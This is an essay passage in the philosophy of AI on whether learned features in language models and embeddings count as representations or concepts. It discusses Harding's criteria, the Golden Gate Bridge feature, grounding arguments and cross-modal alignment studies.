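Before asking whether a feature is a concept, we can ask whether it is a representation at all. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

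1. It carries information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. It can misrepresent the property.

Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

If subjects are singular half the time and plural half the time, the uncertainty H(Z) is 1 bit. An activation that always lets us guess whether the subject is singular or plural with 90 per cent accuracy leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. A successful probe shows that the first condition holds.

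Carrying information is a very weak requirement for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that if representing something only meant carrying information about it, nothing special would stop language models from representing the world. By that standard, smoke would also represent fire, since it carries information about fire.

To test the second condition, an experimenter removes the information and checks whether performance gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the edit removes information about whether the subject is singular, each should get about 50 per cent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the edit has changed something about tense and left the information that the subject is singular intact. Nobody knows exactly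 how the later layers use an activation, so Harding requires that the edit reduce the information available to every plausible probe that works. The edit must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties nearly unchanged.

The third condition is that the system can misrepresent the property. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. If BERT had no information about the word's part of speech, the representation would be missing rather than false.

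Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise the third condition differently. In their version, the experimenter inserts information about a property into an input that lacks it and checks whether the model then treats the input as having that property. This test causes an error, while Harding's corrects one that the model made by itself. Almost every steering experiment also causes an error, but correcting a natural error is better evidence because it shows that the feature can be wrong in normal use, not only when someone tampers with it.

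Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that a test for representation doesn't need Harding's third condition, that misrepresentation should explain failure. A driver whose map of Toronto is wrong about everything except the highways will still do well on the highways, and a driver who reads a correct map upside down could get lost every time. These examples show that a false representation doesn't always cause failure and that a true one doesn't guarantee success, but they don't show that a state could represent something it could never be wrong about.

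Yetman's other criticism matters more for concepts. Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time, but a map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other. Yetman therefore asks whether the information supports robust behaviour across everything the feature is relevant to, which is much closer to Evans's constraint. Othello-GPT shows how a feature can meet Harding's conditions without meeting Yetman's broader standard. It uses its board features to find legal moves, but there is no good evidence that it can use them for other questions about the board.

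Neither philosopher claims that a model that meets these conditions has concepts. Harding describes her conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, and Yetman stays neutral on whether a model's representations are concepts.

### Features as a first tier of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz divide machine understanding into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms features that connect the different ways something can appear. It understands the state of the world when it connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It has principled understanding when it finds a rule that replaces many memorised facts.

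The main example of the first tier is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to the bridge's name, to pictures of it, and to descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF". Other bridges and landmarks in San Francisco activate it only weakly, so it isn't just a feature for bridges or for famous places.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that training encourages a model to form such features. Predicting what comes after a mention of the bridge is easier if the model treats all mentions of it alike, and training won't preserve a distinction that never improves prediction. They therefore think features let a model recognise the same thing in different forms, as concepts do for people. They also think models understand things in a radically different way from people, partly because a model may use several mechanisms in parallel for the same task.

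Evans's constraint raises a difficulty for this order of tiers. On his account, having a concept of Michael Jordan partly consists in being able to think things about him, so nobody can have the concept first and gain that ability later. A model with the first tier and none of the second would have something less than concepts. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that they claim only a functional resemblance, and that recognising the same thing in different guises is a real part of what concepts do. The disagreement would then be about how many of a concept's functions a feature must perform to count as a concept.

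### Can relations supply meaning?

The features that co-occurrence produces depend entirely on relations among words. According to conceptual role semantics, those relations may be enough to make a feature a concept, because the content of an internal state depends on its role in relation to other states. Harding reports that Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) suggested this approach for language models. It works well for a word like "Pegasus", which refers to nothing but has a meaning we can explain by relating it to "horse", "wing" and "myth". If relations can provide the meaning of "Pegasus", they might provide at least part of the meaning of "horse".

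The difficulty is that "horse" also refers to horses. Harding describes two ways to add reference. One gives meaning two parts, a role inside the model and a separate causal link to the world. The other extends the role beyond the model to include what the system responds to and does. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) look for the link in the model's task. They suggest that current fine-tuning methods encourage models to perform tasks that involve the world as well as text.

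Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagined an octopus that listens in on messages between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate them. When one islander asks how to use sticks to fight off a bear, the octopus can't say, because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears. They thought responding coherently to new situations from form alone would require memorising infinitely many pairs of inputs and responses.

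Language models often succeed on cases that can't have been in their training text, contrary to the prediction that they would behave like a memorised list. Yetman compares such a list to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and has no answer for 13 × 12. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired colour names with RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. The examples came from one part of the spectrum and the test codes from another. The model's top three answers included the right name 34 per cent of the time. The researchers then rotated the colours, so that every name had a new code but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they paired names and codes at random.

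The result for rotated colours supports both sides. The model must represent how colours relate to one another, because it used those relations to name colours it hadn't seen in the examples. But it did just as well when "red" was paired with the wrong code, so it was the sixty examples, not those relations, that tied the word to a particular colour. Bender and Koller's claim about meaning therefore survives, at least for reference, even though their claim about behaviour failed.

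### Who decides that a feature means "airplane"?

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) raises a related doubt about the names given to learned features. An image network trained to recognise places such as airfields and hangars, but not planes, developed a neuron that researchers labelled "airplane". The neuron responds to the part of the picture where people see a plane, but the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars in the same place. The researchers' software also chose the label from a fixed list, so even the best match could be wrong.

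Räz adopts an undemanding version of the abilities view, on which a network has a concept if it can pick out the things that fall under it and has learned some of the relevant inferences, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur. He thinks there is evidence that networks learn such inferences, but he doubts whether we can tell which concept a network has from a limited set of examples. He recommends using several independent methods and artificial data in which researchers have labelled the intermediate properties as well as the final classes.

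His example is a version of a problem W. V. O. Quine raised about people. If a speaker of an unfamiliar language points at a rabbit and says "gavagai", the word might mean the animal, its ears or its fur. Few people conclude that the speaker has no concept of a rabbit. Similarly, people have to interpret a feature to call it "airplane", but this doesn't show that the feature means nothing until someone interprets it.

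However, we have more evidence about what the speaker means, because we can ask whether two ears are one gavagai or two and observe how the speaker uses the word in many other sentences. We can only test an isolated neuron in an image classifier on new pictures, such as shiny tubes that aren't planes and wooden planes that don't shine. A feature used in a wide range of inferences would be open to fewer interpretations, which is another reason combination matters.

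### Could the structure itself fix reference?

One reply to the grounding problem is that the relations among words may be distinctive enough to determine what they refer to. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) tested whether such relations could link words to images and sounds without paired examples.

They used the GloVe method to build three embeddings. The first came from 840 billion tokens of web text. The second came from about 9 million images labelled with the objects in them, and two objects co-occurred if they were in the same image. The third came from about 2 million ten-second sound clips, labelled in the same way. For each embedding, they made a table of how similar every item was to every other. They then matched the items in one table with those in another and measured how well the similarities agreed.

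Three items show how this works. Suppose that the text embedding gives these similarities, and that the image embedding has three unlabelled items, A, B and C:

| Text | Similarity | Images | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.8 | A–B | 0.7 |
| dog–car | 0.3 | B–C | 0.25 |
| cat–car | 0.2 | A–C | 0.1 |

If A is the cat, B the dog and C the car, the two lists rank the pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. The other five ways of matching the letters to the items all give a correlation of 0.5 or less. We can therefore identify the cat from its relations to the other items.

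Roads and Love sampled up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy. The more items a matching got right, the better the similarities agreed. The correlation between accuracy and agreement was 0.99 for text with images, and 0.92 for text with sounds and for images with sounds. For text and images, it depended heavily on the number of items:

| Number of items | Correlation between accuracy and agreement |
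|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

More items help because each one has more relations to distinguish it. Roads and Love measured how rarely a wrong matching agrees better than the right one, on a scale where 1 means never. Adding a third embedding raised this score from 0.50 to 0.61 with ten items, but only from 0.945 to 0.954 with 59. Mistakes within a category reduced agreement much less than mistakes between categories. Swapping two fruits, for example, reduced it by about an eighth as much as swapping a fruit with a musical instrument.

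These results show that relations contain a great deal of information about the right matching, but they don't show that a learner could find that matching. There are about 10⁸⁰ ways to match 59 items, and Roads and Love leave finding the right one to later work. The images and sounds also weren't fully independent of language, because people or software had already sorted them into named categories such as "dog". When the researchers repeated the test with image embeddings computed from the pixels alone, the scores were still fairly high, which partly addresses this concern.

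Some structures can't determine which of their points matches which thing in the world. In the ideal circle of months, similarity depends only on the interval between two months. Rotating the circle by any number of months or reflecting it leaves all the similarities unchanged, so there are 24 equally good ways to match its points with the real months. The circle determines the order of the months, but not the direction or which point is January. Links to words like "ski" and "beach" would settle the matching only if something else determined what those words refer to.

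Even a unique matching wouldn't be enough for reference. A map of an imaginary town that happens to fit a real town perfectly still isn't a map of the real town, because the real town had no influence on how it was made. Text does have a causal link to the world, since people wrote about cats partly because of cats. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models can refer by belonging to the right kind of linguistic community, as a person can refer to Aristotle after only hearing his name. If they are right, words in a model's output refer because of how people use them, and co-occurrence structure only helps the model use them well.

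### Do all networks converge on the same structure?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose more generally that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared model of the reality behind their data, whether they train on text or images. Their theoretical argument uses pointwise mutual information (PMI). For an idealised network that learns which observations occur together, the inner product of two observations' representations approaches their PMI plus a constant.

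Suppose a fox and a rabbit appear together three times as often as they would by chance. If every event produces exactly one image and one description, images of foxes and rabbits will also co-occur three times as often as they would by chance, and so will their descriptions. The two networks will then learn the same table of similarities.

The argument is valid for this idealised world, but real text and images don't fit it. A photograph shows details that no caption mentions, and a sentence about freedom of speech has no matching photograph. People also choose what to write about. If fables often put foxes and rabbits together, the pair might co-occur six times as often as chance in text but only three times as often in photographs, and the two networks would learn different similarities.

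Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of data carry different information. Agreement between the language and image models they compared rose as the language models improved, but only to about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Even complete convergence wouldn't determine which point on the circle of months represents January.

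### Two cases compared

We can now apply these criteria to a feature that comes directly from word counts and to one that researchers have steered in a language model.

| Criterion | Circle of months in a static embedding | Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the information | Met | Met |
| The system uses the information | Met, but only for predicting nearby words | Partly met: strengthening it changes answers, but removal is untested |
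| Can misrepresent | Failed for "May" | Partly met: steering causes errors, but correcting a natural error is untested |
| Helps the system to sort and infer | Failed | Untested, though Claude itself can do both |
| Combines freely with other features | Failed | Untested |
| Keeps a relation apart from its reverse | Failed | Untested |
| Keeps different senses apart | Failed for "May" | Untested |
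| Internal relations fix what it refers to | Failed | Untested |

The vector for "May" lies off the circle, but this probably isn't misrepresentation by Harding's test, which requires that correcting the error improve performance. Moving the vector onto the circle would probably make word2vec worse at predicting the word's neighbours, since many of them go with the verb. The same vector has to serve for both the month and the verb, so it can't keep the two senses apart.

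The circle of months in a static embedding fails the tests of inference and combination because the embedding only scores pairs of words. A person can use the vectors to sort months or solve analogies, but the person does the reasoning. The same circle is a better candidate for a concept inside a language model, where it contributes to calendar arithmetic.

The bridge feature has not failed any criterion outright, but most of the criteria that separate concepts from simpler representations remain untested. Claude can write that the Golden Gate Bridge is longer than the Brooklyn Bridge, or the reverse, but nobody has shown that this feature contributes to both sentences. Nor has anyone shown that it plays the same part when Claude discusses the bridge's colour, its history and what would happen if it closed. To find out, researchers could remove the feature and ask a wide range of questions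 about the bridge, with the same questions about the Brooklyn Bridge as a control. If all kinds of answers about the Golden Gate Bridge got worse while those about the Brooklyn Bridge did not, the feature would come close to meeting Evans's constraint.

If Claude answered just as well without the feature, it could still have the concept of the bridge on the abilities view, because it could still do what the concept requires. On the representation view, the concept would have to be somewhere else in the network, perhaps spread over several features that can each replace the others.
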